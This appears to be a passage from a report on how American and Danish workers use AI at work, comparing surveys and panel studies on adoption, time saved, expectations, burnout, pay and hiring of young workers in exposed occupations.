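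Giving the receptionist more chances to use AI could narrow the difference between her and the analyst if she gains as much from each use as the analyst does. Access alone would not be enough if she gains less each time, perhaps because the tool suits her work badly or nobody has shown her how to use it.

### What reports of speed and creativity are worth

The gains in speed and creativity that Jones describes are self-reported, and even a careful employee may misjudge how much time she saves. Suppose a report used to take her three hours and now takes two, but she later spends 45 minutes correcting the AI's mistakes. She has saved 15 minutes but may well remember saving an hour. Her answer about speed also would not show whether her manager found the new report better or worse than the old one.

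The survey has no comparison group either. An employee who has become faster over the past year has also had another year of practice, and may have an easier workload or more helpful colleagues. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers need a comparison group of similar people who did the same work without it. Controlled experiments provide one and can measure output directly.

Asking only users can also inflate the results. For example, if 100 employees try AI, 40 might find it useful enough to keep using every week. If 36 of those 40 tell a pollster that AI makes them faster, the published figure is 90%, even though they are only 36% of the employees who tried it.

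The Federal Reserve's *Employment and Job Quality*, which covers 2025, found that one in four workers had used generative AI for their job in the previous month. Among people who had used it, 81% agreed that it saves them time. If that percentage holds for the people who used it at work, about one in five workers used it for their job and agree that it saves them time.

Self-reports can understate the benefits of AI as well as overstate them. Employees who expect more work if they admit to working faster have a reason to play down the time they save, at least if they doubt that their answers will stay confidential. The size and direction of the error may vary between workplaces.

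Self-reports can still show how many people think AI helps them and in what way. In the Federal Reserve survey, 81% of users agreed that AI saves time, but only 52% agreed that it improves the quality of their work and 55% that it enables new tasks. General enthusiasm could raise all three figures, but it would not easily explain the gap between time and quality. Researchers can also use Kemp's finding about coding and automation to decide which uses to examine first, even if the employees overestimate how much they gain.

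What AI users report can also show how far AI has changed work. Gallup found that many workers notice benefits in individual tasks, but relatively few say AI has fundamentally changed how work gets done across their organisation. People merely repeating publicity about AI would probably have claimed more.

For some parts of a job, the worker is the best source. Timing a nurse can show that she finishes her paperwork sooner, but only she can say whether she feels less rushed or enjoys the work more. The AJQS relies on workers to say whether they feel respected and have enough time for their tasks. If Gallup asked AI users how those things had changed since they started using AI, the answers would still be self-reports, but they would be about job quality and not just speed.

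## Other surveys of workers: use, time saved and expectations

The AJQS is one survey with one way of asking about AI, but several other organisations also asked American workers about AI in 2026. Their results help to check the AJQS's figure for how many workers use AI, and they give more detail on who gets the benefits that users report.

### How many workers use AI

Gallup's separate workforce survey found the same share of regular AI users as the AJQS. Kemp, in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, reports that Gallup questioned 23,717 employees from 4 to 19 February 2026, while the AJQS was under way. Twenty-eight percent used AI in their role a few times a week or more, 13% used it daily and 50% used it at least a few times a year. Gallup draws on the same standing panel for both surveys, so the match is weaker confirmation than a match between independent samples would be.

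Ipsos provides a more independent check. It recruits its own panel at random from home addresses and gives members without internet access a tablet and a connection. For its *Groundwork Collaborative Survey*, Ipsos interviewed 1,533 people in or close to the workforce between 11 and 16 June 2026. Of the 1,309 who had jobs, 29% used AI at work at least a few times a week.

Other totals are much higher. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 38% of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work. According to the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, 55% of workers have used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks.

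| Source | Respondents and dates | What counts as using AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Workers, 2025 | Generative AI for the job in the past month | 25% |
| Kemp | 23,717 employees, February 2026 | AI in their role, a few times a week or more | 28% |
| Ipsos | 1,309 employed people, June 2026 | AI tools at work, a few times a week or more | 29% |
| Pew Research Center | Employed people among 5,119 adults, February 2026 | Chatbots for tasks at work | 38% |
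| Bick and colleagues | Workers among about 5,000 adults, May 2026 | Generative AI for the job | 45% |
| Lazer and colleagues | 20,275 workers, June to August 2026 | AI for work at least once a month | 45% |
| Census Bureau | Workers, March 2026 | AI for at least one of 11 tasks | 55% |

Estimates of AI use differ partly because the survey questions cover different periods. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, 45% of workers said in May 2026 that they use generative AI for their job, but only 39% had used it in the previous week that spring, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. The Census Bureau's total is 55%, but 30% of those users had not used AI in the previous week. That leaves about 39% of all workers, so the two surveys' totals are compatible. Of the Census Bureau's users, 24% had used AI every day in the previous week, or about 13% of all workers,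 which is also Gallup's figure for daily use in February.

The AJQS figure covers workers who use AI at least once a week, which is a stricter measure than having used it last week. Someone who uses AI two or three times a month is not a weekly user but has a fair chance of having used it in any given week. In the Ipsos survey, 10% of workers used AI a few times a month. If six in ten of them had used it in the week before a survey, the 29% would become 35%, which is not far from 39%.

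The figures also depend on how each survey defines AI and asks about it. The Census Bureau's examples of AI include machine learning, virtual agents and voice recognition, and a list of 11 tasks may remind people of uses they would otherwise forget. The Federal Reserve asked only about generative AI and told respondents not to count AI results in search engines. Its 25% is also older than the other figures, but that can't fully explain the difference, because Bick and colleagues had already found 33% in August 2024.

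Another possible reason is how respondents joined the surveys. Lazer and colleagues and Bick and colleagues both use online panels that people choose to join, and these people may be more comfortable with technology than the average worker. Both found 45%, compared with the 39% of workers on the randomly recruited Ipsos panel who use AI at least a few times a month. The effect is probably modest, since Bick and colleagues report that their figures for ChatGPT use closely match those from other surveys, including one with a random sample of addresses.

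In a SurveyMonkey poll of 1,686 workers and students in July, 29% used AI daily, according to Quasa's *Survey* (2026). That looks like an outlier, since Ipsos had found 17% a month earlier.

The share of people who say they never use AI depends heavily on which answers they can choose from. It was 54% in the AJQS but 36% in the Ipsos survey, where another 23% chose "rarely". Without that option, someone who tried a chatbot twice last year might well choose "never".

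Gallup has the longest series on AI at work. Its *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years* puts the share of employees who use AI at least a few times a year at 21% in 2023 and 40% in 2025. beSpacific's *AI Use at Work Rises* gives 45% for August 2025, and Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) gives 50% for February 2026 and 53% for the third quarter of 2026. Between the 40% and 53% readings, daily use doubled from 8% to 16%. The share of employees using AI grew by only a third, so existing users must be turning to it more often.

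Near-daily AI use, whether at work or at home, has grown faster. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share of adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. Few people work six days a week, so much of that growth must come from use outside work.

### Who saves time

Lazer and colleagues give the most detailed account of who saves time. They count workers as saving time if they use AI for work at least monthly and say it saves them at least an hour a week. By this definition, 33% of workers save time. Nine percent save at least eight hours a week, and this group accounts for more than half of the total time saved.

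A small share of workers can account for much of the time saved. In a group of 100 workers, nine save at least eight hours each, or at least 72 hours in total. Another 24 save between one and eight hours each. If they average three hours, they also save 72 hours in total. The other 67 either don't use AI regularly or save less than an hour.

The distribution is even more unequal when Lazer and colleagues value each hour by the worker's household income, with the top 10% of workers accounting for 68% of the total value. Household income is a rough measure of what an hour of someone's work is worth, since it includes a spouse's pay. The employer, rather than the worker, may also be the one who gains from the hour.

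Fifty-nine percent of workers with a graduate degree save at least an hour a week with AI, compared with 20% of high school graduates. Most of that difference comes from whether people use AI at all. Seventy-four percent of workers with a graduate degree use it at least monthly, compared with 30% of high school graduates. Among these users, about 80% of those with a graduate degree (59/74) and 67% of high school graduates (20/30) save an hour or more a week.

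If high school graduates used AI as widely as people with graduate degrees, and 67% of users still saved an hour, about 49% of high school graduates would save time instead of 20%, closing roughly three-quarters of the gap. This calculation is optimistic because the high school graduates who don't use AI now probably have jobs in which it would help less.

Time savings also rise with household income. Fifty-four percent of workers in households that earn $100,000 or more save at least an hour, compared with 19% in households below $50,000. The gap between men (38%) and women (27%) is smaller, and may exist partly because men use AI more often. The Census Bureau found that 30% of male users and 17% of female users had used it every day in the previous week.

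Thirty-nine percent of workers aged 25 to 44 save time with AI, compared with 28% of those aged 45 to 64 and 25% of those aged 18 to 24. The Federal Reserve found a similar pattern in use in 2025, when 31% of workers aged 30 to 44 used generative AI, compared with 20% of those under 30. Workers under 25 more often have jobs in shops and restaurants, and time savings vary widely by industry. Seventy-four percent of workers in information and technology save at least an hour, compared with 26% in health care and social assistance and 20% in hospitality or service.

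Time savings also rise with seniority. Similarly, in Kemp's February figures, 21% of leaders who use AI said it had an extremely positive effect on their productivity, compared with 13% of employees who use AI and manage nobody.

The Census Bureau's results cast doubt on the size of the savings at the top. The bureau asked people who had used AI in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed to finish their work without it. A quarter said less than an hour, 31% said one to two hours, 15% said three to four and 15% said more than four. Ten percent said they had saved no time, and 3% said they had needed extra time because of AI. CBS News presented some of these figures as savings "per task", but the question was about a week's work.

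About 39% of workers had used AI in that week, and 15% of them saved more than four hours, which is about 6% of all workers. Lazer and colleagues report that 9% saved at least eight hours. Timing may explain a little of the difference, since the Census survey took place in March and AI use was growing. The self-selected online sample may explain more, and so may the difference between recalling last week and estimating a typical week.

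The Census figures support the claim that a few people save most of the time. If the four groups saved an average of half an hour, an hour and a half, three and a half hours and seven hours a week, the highest group, about 6% of all workers, would account for nearly half of the hours saved. The average saving across everyone with a job would be about 50 minutes a week.

A third survey gives a similar total. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, estimate that AI saved 2.2% of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.4% in late 2024. That is 53 minutes in a 40-hour week. The figures from Lazer and colleagues imply at least 58 minutes, even if every worker saved only the minimum for their group, and probably well over an hour.

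Most users say AI saves them at least some time, however the question is worded. In the Census survey, 86% of people who had used AI in the previous week said it saved them time, close to the 81% of users who said so in the Federal Reserve survey. The Census article covers hours but not quality. The best comparison for quality is the Federal Reserve survey, in which 52% of users said AI improved their work. This suggests that a large minority of users work faster without thinking their work is any better.

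Answers about individual tasks are less favourable. Epoch AI, a research group, and Ipsos asked 1,106 employed adults in July 2026 about ten kinds of work. *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that workers said a task took less time in 37% of cases where AI helped with part of it, and in 53% where AI did most or all of it. About one in six tasks took longer than before. Workers can still save time overall if, for example, they save an hour on one report and lose ten minutes on each of two others.

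Some of the saved time also goes to employers. Lazer and colleagues found that 66% of workers who said almost everyone at their workplace uses AI also said their employer had expected more work from them since AI became available, compared with 25% of those who said only a few people use it. AI may not be the cause, because employers that adopt it widely may be demanding in other ways.

### Which tasks people use AI for

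People mostly use AI at work to handle information. In the Census survey, 37% of workers had used it to search for information or technical help, 32% to write, 32% to generate ideas, 31% to interpret, translate or summarise information, and 27% for administrative tasks. CBS News reports that 21% had used it for data analysis and 12% for customer support. These shares are lower partly because fewer people do that work.

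Bick and colleagues deal with this problem by counting only people who do the task. They surveyed 13,920 workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Respondents named their occupation and saw its ten most important tasks, taken from a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. They ticked the tasks that were part of their job, and those who used generative AI then ticked the ones it regularly helped with.

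Sixty-one percent of workers who read documents to gather technical information use AI for it, the highest share for any task. The shares for writing research reports (61%) and analysing data for trends (57%) are close to that. Nobody reported using AI to drive a truck, present a menu to customers or collect biological specimens from patients. By occupation, use ranges from 87% of computer and information research scientists to 5% of animal caretakers. About 80% of personal financial advisers and about 80% of chief executives use AI, compared with 11% of fast food workers.

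Desk jobs have high rates of use partly because they consist of many such tasks. No single task has a rate above 70%, but about one in six occupations does. Suppose a financial adviser's job has five such tasks, and an adviser has a 30% chance of using AI for each. If the chances were independent, 83% of advisers would use AI for at least one task. A cleaner with only one such task, such as writing messages to clients, would have a 30% chance of using AI at all. The real difference is smaller because people who use AI for one task tend to use it for others.

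Not all desk jobs have high AI use. Bick and colleagues compared actual AI use with the level predicted by a common exposure score. The score predicts that 54% of receptionists and information clerks would use AI, but only 8% do. For medical secretaries, the prediction is 61% and the actual share is 17%. These workers handle confidential records and follow fixed procedures, and some may have less experience with the software.

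Special education teachers use AI at well above the predicted rate (71% against 39%), and so, more surprisingly, do laundry and dry-cleaning workers (49% against 21%). Bick and colleagues suggest that freedom in how to do the work encourages people to find uses for AI. Some of the odder results may be due to chance, because the analysis includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents, a sample size that gives a margin of error of more than 20 points.

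The Federal Reserve found more direct evidence that freedom at work matters for AI use. Thirty percent of employees who often or always control how they complete their tasks use generative AI, compared with 20% of those with less control. An employee who can choose her own methods can try a chatbot without asking anyone. The AJQS counts this freedom towards job quality, so the finding bears on whether good jobs lead to AI use. Education may again explain some of the difference in use, since 62% of employees with at least a bachelor's degree have this control, compared with 48% of those with a high school education or less.

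Workers who do the same task differ greatly in whether they use AI for it. In Bick and colleagues' analysis, the task explains only 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. Adding the worker's education, age, sex and race raises that to 13%, and allowing for each worker's general tendency to use AI raises it to 44%. Some people use AI for most of what they do, while others with the same tasks and similar backgrounds hardly use it.

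Education therefore seems to matter mainly because it leads to jobs with more tasks that suit AI. Graduates may still use AI somewhat more than non-graduates who do the same task, because education can add little to the explained variation even when the two groups' averages differ. Experience with AI also plays a part. Workers who had been using generative AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in the same occupation, although keener people probably started sooner.

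Employees who use AI for specialised tasks are more likely to report productivity gains. In Gallup figures that Human Progress reprinted, 77% of employees who use AI for coding said it had improved their productivity, compared with 68% for writing and editing and 65% for search or research. Employees who use AI often are more likely to have specialised tools. Gallup found in 2025 that 22% of them had coding assistants, compared with 8% of less frequent users.

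So far, AI has changed the content of jobs less than the time some tasks take. Kemp reports that in Gallup's third-quarter survey, frequent users said they spend less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in collaboration or mental effort. However, Epoch AI found that one in five workers now uses AI for at least one task that previously went to a coworker or contractor. This may save the worker time, but a contractor who used to do the task loses that income.

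### Who workers expect to benefit

In the Ipsos survey, 51% of workers said that widespread use of AI at work will benefit only or mostly business owners and executives. Twenty-seven percent expected owners and workers to benefit equally, 6% expected workers to get most or all of the benefit, and 14% said nobody would benefit.

Groundwork Collaborative, the survey's sponsor, is a progressive advocacy group with an interest in the subject, and it titled its summary "Gains at the Top, Pressure for Everyone Else". Ipsos published the wording and full results of the AI questions, so readers can check that interpretation. The answers on who benefits support it fairly well, and respondents could also choose to say that the benefits were split equally or that workers benefited.

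Another, less neutral question required respondents to choose between two views of AI's effect on workers across the economy, and 67% chose the negative one. The negative view combined job losses with greater pressure to produce, so people who expected only one of these could choose it. The positive view combined time saved on repetitive work with help on harder tasks. The question offered no option for people who expected little change.

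Workers were more hopeful about their own jobs. Thirty-four percent said AI would improve their job by helping with some tasks, and another 34% said it would not affect their job. Twenty-four percent expected it to make their job harder or less satisfying, and 6% expected it to replace them. Groundwork Collaborative describes a workforce that is "bracing for AI rather than embracing it", which fits workers' answers about the economy better than their answers about their own jobs.

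Workers with more education and higher pay are much more hopeful about their own jobs. Forty-six percent of workers with a college degree expect AI to improve their job, compared with 19% of those with a high school education. About 40% of workers who earn more than $100,000 expect an improvement, while more than a fifth of those who earn less than $50,000 expect AI to make their job worse. Pessimism about the whole economy is about equally common across income and education levels, so many well-paid workers must expect to do better than other people.

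Lazer and colleagues found that 51% of workers who use AI think it is making people in their line of work more productive, compared with 10% of other workers. Users may know more about what the tools can do, but they are also more likely to have jobs in which AI is useful.

In a survey by the Conference Board, a business research group, nearly 40% of workers said advanced AI tools had improved their job satisfaction, and 6.7% said AI had harmed it, according to Recruiting Headlines' *Job Satisfaction Soars to Record High, Powered by Early AI Adopters* (2026). The 40% is surprisingly high if it refers to all workers. Only about 45% use AI at least monthly, so nearly all of them would have to be more satisfied with their jobs because of it. The Conference Board may have asked a narrower group, or its respondents may use AI more than most workers.

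Overall job satisfaction in the same survey was a record 68.9%. It was 76% in households that earn $150,000 or more and 45.3% in those that earn less than $25,000. Since AI users tend to earn more, they would probably be more satisfied than other workers even if AI did nothing for them. Allan Schweyer, a researcher at the Conference Board, suggested that people may simply be grateful to have a job in uncertain times.

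Gallup's results on employee engagement are much bleaker. Harter (2026), in *U.S. Employee Engagement Below 30% for First Time in 15 Years*, reports that fewer employees are clear about what their employer expects of them or feel that someone at work cares about them. Engagement, Gallup's measure of how involved and enthusiastic people are, is a higher standard than satisfaction. An employee who likes her pay and hours but no longer knows what her manager wants could be satisfied but not engaged.

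Workers who use AI frequently are twice as likely to fear that it will displace them, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. A programmer may enjoy her work more with an AI assistant and still worry about losing her job.

### Where the results agree and where they differ

The survey results agree most clearly on education. The Federal Reserve's 2025 figures show this in the most detail, and they can be compared with the share of employees in quality jobs from the 2025 AJQS.

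| Education | Used generative AI in the past month | In a quality job (AJQS) | Says AI will improve their career | Worried AI will replace their job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 10% | 28% | 12% | 17% |
| Some college or technical degree | 17% | 33% | 17% | 21% |
| Associate degree | 20% | 35% | 18% | 21% |
| Bachelor's degree | 34% | 47% | 25% | 23% |
| Graduate degree | 43% | 54% | 29% | 20% |

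AI use and job quality both rise with education, with the largest increase in each at the bachelor's degree. These rates also give a better estimate of how much of the AJQS gap education could explain. The estimate assumes that 30% of employees have a high school education or less, 15% some college, 11% an associate degree, 27% a bachelor's degree and 17% a graduate degree. Combined with the rates, these shares reproduce the overall totals of 24% using AI and 39% in quality jobs.

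If AI users and non-users with the same education were equally likely to have quality jobs, about 44% of all users and 37% of all non-users would have one, a gap of about 7 points due to education alone. The gap between weekly users and everyone else in the 2026 AJQS is about 17 points, so education would account for roughly two-fifths of it. The rest could come from occupation, industry, freedom at work or an effect of AI itself. This estimate is only approximate because it combines past-month use in one survey with job quality in another.

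The education gap is narrower among people who already use AI. The Census Bureau found that 75% of users with at least a bachelor's degree had used it in the previous week, compared with 59% of users with a high school education or less. Similarly, Lazer and colleagues found that high school graduates are much less likely to use AI but, when they do, only somewhat less likely to save an hour.

In several surveys, workers with higher incomes use AI more, save more time and have higher hopes for their own jobs, and leaders report larger gains than the people they manage. The surveys differ on the size of the largest time savings and, most of all, on how fearful workers are.

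Surveys disagree about workers' fear partly because their questions are worded differently, and people can worry about something they think unlikely. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, September 2026) reported that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. In Gallup's February survey, 18% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI or automation would eliminate their job within five years. Only 6% told Ipsos that AI will replace their job.

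The groups with the most fear differ from survey to survey, and wording does not explain why. In the Federal Reserve's figures, worry hardly varies with education. Groundwork Collaborative found that 10% of workers who earn less than $50,000 expect AI to replace their job, compared with 5% of high earners. The shares were 12% among Black workers and 4% among White workers. Lazer and colleagues found that 22% of workers with limited experience who usually follow instructions expect AI to have only a negative effect on their job over the next five years, compared with 9% of those who set strategy.

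These results suggest that low-paid and junior workers are the most afraid, but Gallup found more fear among frequent users, who tend to be better paid. Both could be true if frequent users at every level of pay worry more than their colleagues. Employers' decisions may add to the fear. Kemp reports that 23% of employees in organisations that have adopted AI say their employer is cutting staff, compared with 16% elsewhere. Employees in those organisations are also more likely to report hiring (34% against 28%), but in those with 10,000 or more staff, slightly more employees report cuts (33%) than growth (30%).

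## Studies that follow workers over time

A panel survey can compare an AI user with herself a year earlier, as well as with other people, who may differ from her in ways nobody measured. If an accountant has always been more ambitious than her colleague, that may explain why her job is better than his, but it is a weaker explanation for why her job improved in the year she started using AI.

This kind of comparison removes lasting differences between people, but not the effects of events that change the job and AI use together. Suppose a company promotes a clerk to team leader in March and gives all its team leaders an AI assistant in April. Her pay, influence and AI use all rise between two yearly interviews, and the comparison would wrongly attribute the effects of the promotion to AI. Panel studies also lose participants over time, and people who have lost their jobs may be among the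 most likely to drop out.

### What the AJQS panel can show

In the AJQS's repeat interviews, 15% of employees in non-quality jobs changed employer within a year, compared with 8% of those in quality jobs. People may leave bad jobs when they can, but age probably explains part of the difference. Gallup also found that 23% of Generation Z workers had changed employers in the past year, and the youngest employees were the least likely to have quality jobs. The turnover figures do not show whether the people who moved ended up in better jobs, or whether AI influenced the moves.

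Researchers cannot use the first two rounds to test whether workers start using AI before they get better jobs, because Gallup asked about AI use only in the second. The third round, which the Upjohn Institute expects in 2027, will make this possible. Researchers could then compare weekly AI users with people who never used it, among those who were in non-quality jobs in 2026. If AI use leads to better jobs, a larger share of the users than of the non-users should have quality jobs by 2027. To test the reverse, researchers could take people who never used AI in 2026 and check whether those in quality jobs that year were more likely to have started using it by 2027.

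The panel is large enough to compare how often AI users and non-users move into quality jobs. Suppose 10,000 employees answer in both 2026 and 2027. Based on the 2026 percentages, those in non-quality jobs would include about 1,340 weekly AI users and 3,670 people who never use it. If the underlying rate of moving into quality jobs were 20% in both groups, chance could easily produce a two-point difference between them, but not a five-point difference.

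A fair test would also match people on their starting scores. A job whose five scores add up to 9 needs to improve by only one point to qualify as a quality job, while a job with a total of 13 needs five. If AI users in non-quality jobs tend to start closer to the cut-off than non-users, more of them will cross it even if AI has no effect. Some people will also cross it in either direction just because they answered a question differently that day, so changes in the average score would be more informative than changes in whether a job qualifies.

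### AI use, engagement and burnout

Another Gallup survey, the Gallup Workforce Panel, has already collected several years of answers about AI from the same people. Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, used it to study 33,743 US employees aged 20 to 65 between 2023 and early 2026. More than 60% of them answered at least twice. Of those, 43% changed their level of AI use at least once, and only these people can be compared with themselves at different levels of use. Most of them moved towards heavier use, but 7% of frequent users said in the next round that they never or hardly ever used AI.

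Makridis works for Gallup as well as several universities, and Gallup owns the data. His main conclusion, that AI helps employees most where managers communicate well, suits a company that sells advice on management. But he also publishes the stricter comparisons in which much of the effect disappears.

Makridis examines whether the link between AI use and employees' experience of work depends on the employer. Employees were asked whether their organisation had communicated a clear plan or strategy for bringing AI into its work. Those who said yes were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI at least a few times a week, even after adjustment for their age, education and other characteristics and for how they rated their workplace.

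He then looked at engagement, burnout and job satisfaction. The main engagement measure combines four questions, including whether employees know what their employer expects of them and whether their opinions seem to count. Makridis reports differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely answers vary. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move an employee from the middle of the ranking to about the 58th percentile.

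Across the whole sample, frequent users without a clear strategy were about as engaged as people who rarely or never used AI, but 0.115 standard deviations more burned out. Frequent users with a clear strategy were about 0.2 standard deviations more engaged. The table shows how much a clear strategy changed the link between frequent AI use and each outcome, under increasingly strict comparisons. For burnout, a negative number is an improvement.

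| Comparison | Engagement | Burnout | Job satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between different employees | +0.21 | −0.07 | +0.14 |
| Same employees over time | +0.06 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Same employees, allowing for trends in their occupation | +0.07 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Employees who changed employer | +0.15 (imprecise) | −0.23 | +0.22 |

About 70% of the engagement difference disappears when Makridis compares the same employees with themselves over time. Most of the original pattern must come from lasting differences between people. For example, cheerful employees might use AI often and also think well of their employer's plans. The remaining difference is small, equivalent to moving someone from the middle of the ranking to about the 52nd percentile. There is no similar calculation for the AJQS gap, but this result is a good reason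 to expect that gap to shrink too in the same comparison.

To get closer to cause and effect, Makridis looked at people who changed employer. When someone moves from a company without an AI plan to one with a plan, the employer changes but the person does not. Gallup does not record who employs its panel members, so Makridis counted a move whenever someone's reported time with their employer fell by more than a year. He then compared each person's answers in the two survey rounds before and after the move.

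Among these job switchers, frequent AI use without a clear strategy was associated with noticeably more burnout (0.272 standard deviations), and having a strategy offset most of that difference. The estimates come from fewer than 4,000 interviews, so they are much less certain than those for the full panel. People also choose their moves, so a nurse who leaves a chaotic hospital for a well-run one may get a clear AI policy, a better supervisor and enough staff on her ward together, and any of these could relieve her burnout.

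A clear strategy seems to remove most, but not all, of the extra burnout that goes with frequent AI use. In the full sample, the association between frequent use and burnout is 0.115 without a clear strategy and 0.041 with one. Among job switchers, it is 0.272 without one and 0.038 with one. Makridis writes that a clear strategy "tends to flip both signs", meaning that AI use then goes with more engagement and less burnout, but his burnout estimates do not quite support this because they remain positive.

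The measure of strategy also depends on employees' perceptions. Employees who get useful feedback are more likely to say that their employer has a clear AI plan, and Makridis suspects that they infer the plan from how their managers behave day to day. Two colleagues in the same office could therefore disagree about whether a plan exists. An employee who has had a good year may also rate both her engagement and her employer's plans more highly. Following the same person over time does not remove this bias, because her mood changes between interviews.

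Nationally, frequent AI use nearly tripled between 2023 and early 2026, but Harter reports that engagement fell below 30% in 2026. Any benefit in well-run workplaces has therefore not been enough to raise national engagement. Gallup also found that 24% of employees think their organisation's culture has improved as it adopts AI, while 25% think it has become worse.

### Pay before and after ChatGPT

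Researchers with access to official records can measure pay more easily than engagement. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys of Danish workers to government records of their monthly earnings, hours and occupations. They invited 115,000 people to take part in late 2023 and again in late 2024, and received about 25,000 complete responses each time. The workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots should be particularly useful, including accounting, software development, office clerical work and teaching.

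Workers who used chatbots with their employers' encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers in the same occupation who had neither used chatbots nor been encouraged to. Those who used them without encouragement earned about 4% more. But both gaps existed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

To find out whether chatbots raised pay, Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences, which measures how a gap between two groups changes. Suppose users earned 109 for every 100 that non-users earned in November 2022. If chatbots then raised users' pay by 5%, users should now earn about 114 for every 100. If users still earn 109, the whole gap must come from something that predates the chatbots.

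Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that chatbots had almost no effect on Danish users' earnings, hourly wages or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 2% in either direction. They also found no effect among people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day. The effects did not clearly differ between teachers, whose pay depends on collective agreements, and software developers, who have more room to negotiate.

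Humlum and Vestergaard compare this with research on office computers. In the 1980s, people who used computers at work earned more than those who did not, and some economists took this as a sign that computer skills raised pay. John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke later showed that people who used pencils at work also earned more. Employers gave both tools to people who were already well paid.

The method assumes that users' and non-users' pay would have grown at the same rate without chatbots. Users' earnings were already growing slightly faster before ChatGPT, so the main estimates adjust for that. The comparison would also miss an effect that reached everyone in an occupation equally, so Humlum and Vestergaard checked the 11 occupations as a whole and found that their share of all Danish earnings and hours held steady at 20%.

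Chatbot users did differ from non-users in one respect: they changed occupation more. By December 2024 the difference amounted to about 4% of a full-time job, roughly as if four more users in every 100 had moved into their current occupation since ChatGPT's release. There was no such trend before the release. The link was strongest in IT support and, less clearly, among office clerks. It was absent among teachers and accountants, whose occupations require years of formal education. This pattern would make sense if chatbots help people do unfamiliar work, but people who have just started a new job may also have more reason to ask a chatbot for help.

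The earnings of AI users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers, and these users tended to enter occupations that pay more. This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that AI use leads to a better job. However, most of the other workers stayed in the same occupation, and people often change occupation because the new one pays more. A better comparison would be with people who changed occupation without using AI.

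The Danish results stop in December 2024, and both the tools and their use have grown a great deal since. Some American evidence points the other way. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, found that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. They compared occupations by how much of the work AI could do, without knowing which workers used it. An occupation's average pay can also rise because employers have stopped hiring beginners, who earn the least.

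### Fewer young workers in exposed occupations

US payroll records suggest that employers are hiring fewer beginners for such work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed records from the payroll company ADP through June 2026. Their sample is a fixed set of firms that together have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. It shows how many people of each age work in each occupation, but not what happens to an individual who starts using AI.

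Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, there were then 89 in the exposed groups and 110 in the others. Since 89 is 19% less than 110, the researchers put young people's employment in the exposed groups 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others. The gap was 15% in July 2025.

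Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by 6%. Employers have mainly cut back on hiring, with no sign of mass layoffs among young workers. Since 2022, young workers have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones.

How people use AI in an occupation also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data from the AI company Anthropic on whether people hand tasks over to its model Claude or work on them with it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where handing tasks over made up more of the use, but not in those where people mostly worked with the model. Among workers in their forties, employment grew slightly faster in occupations with more joint work.

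#### The dispute over timing and interest rates

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive and can slow hiring, so Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, among others, have suggested them as another possible explanation.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. In the version of their sample that goes back to 2018, young people's employment grew by 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth before the adjustment, and 17.8 points less after it. The test is limited because the sensitivity measure relies on data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it could easily miss the effect of higher rates on a software company. The gap also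 kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall, which is better evidence against the interest-rate explanation.

The decline may also have started too early for AI to be the cause. Morgan Frank and colleagues found that exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT. In the ADP data, exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. Roughly the first 13 points of that loss reversed the pandemic gain, returning exposed occupations to their earlier position in late 2022. The reversal doesn't explain the further 17-point decline since then.

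Education is a more serious difficulty, because adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the estimate, from 18 points to 9. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well lowers it to 8 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. Exposure and education are hard to separate because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the adjustment may remove some of AI's real effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. That is reasonable, but the pandemic also disrupted the education of people now in their early twenties.

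Studies of online profiles and job postings disagree about the cause. Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found in résumés and job postings that fewer people were entering junior roles. Lambert and Schindler used professional profiles and job postings, and found that adjusting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and employment. In the ADP data, most of the gap remains after a similar adjustment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the different data.

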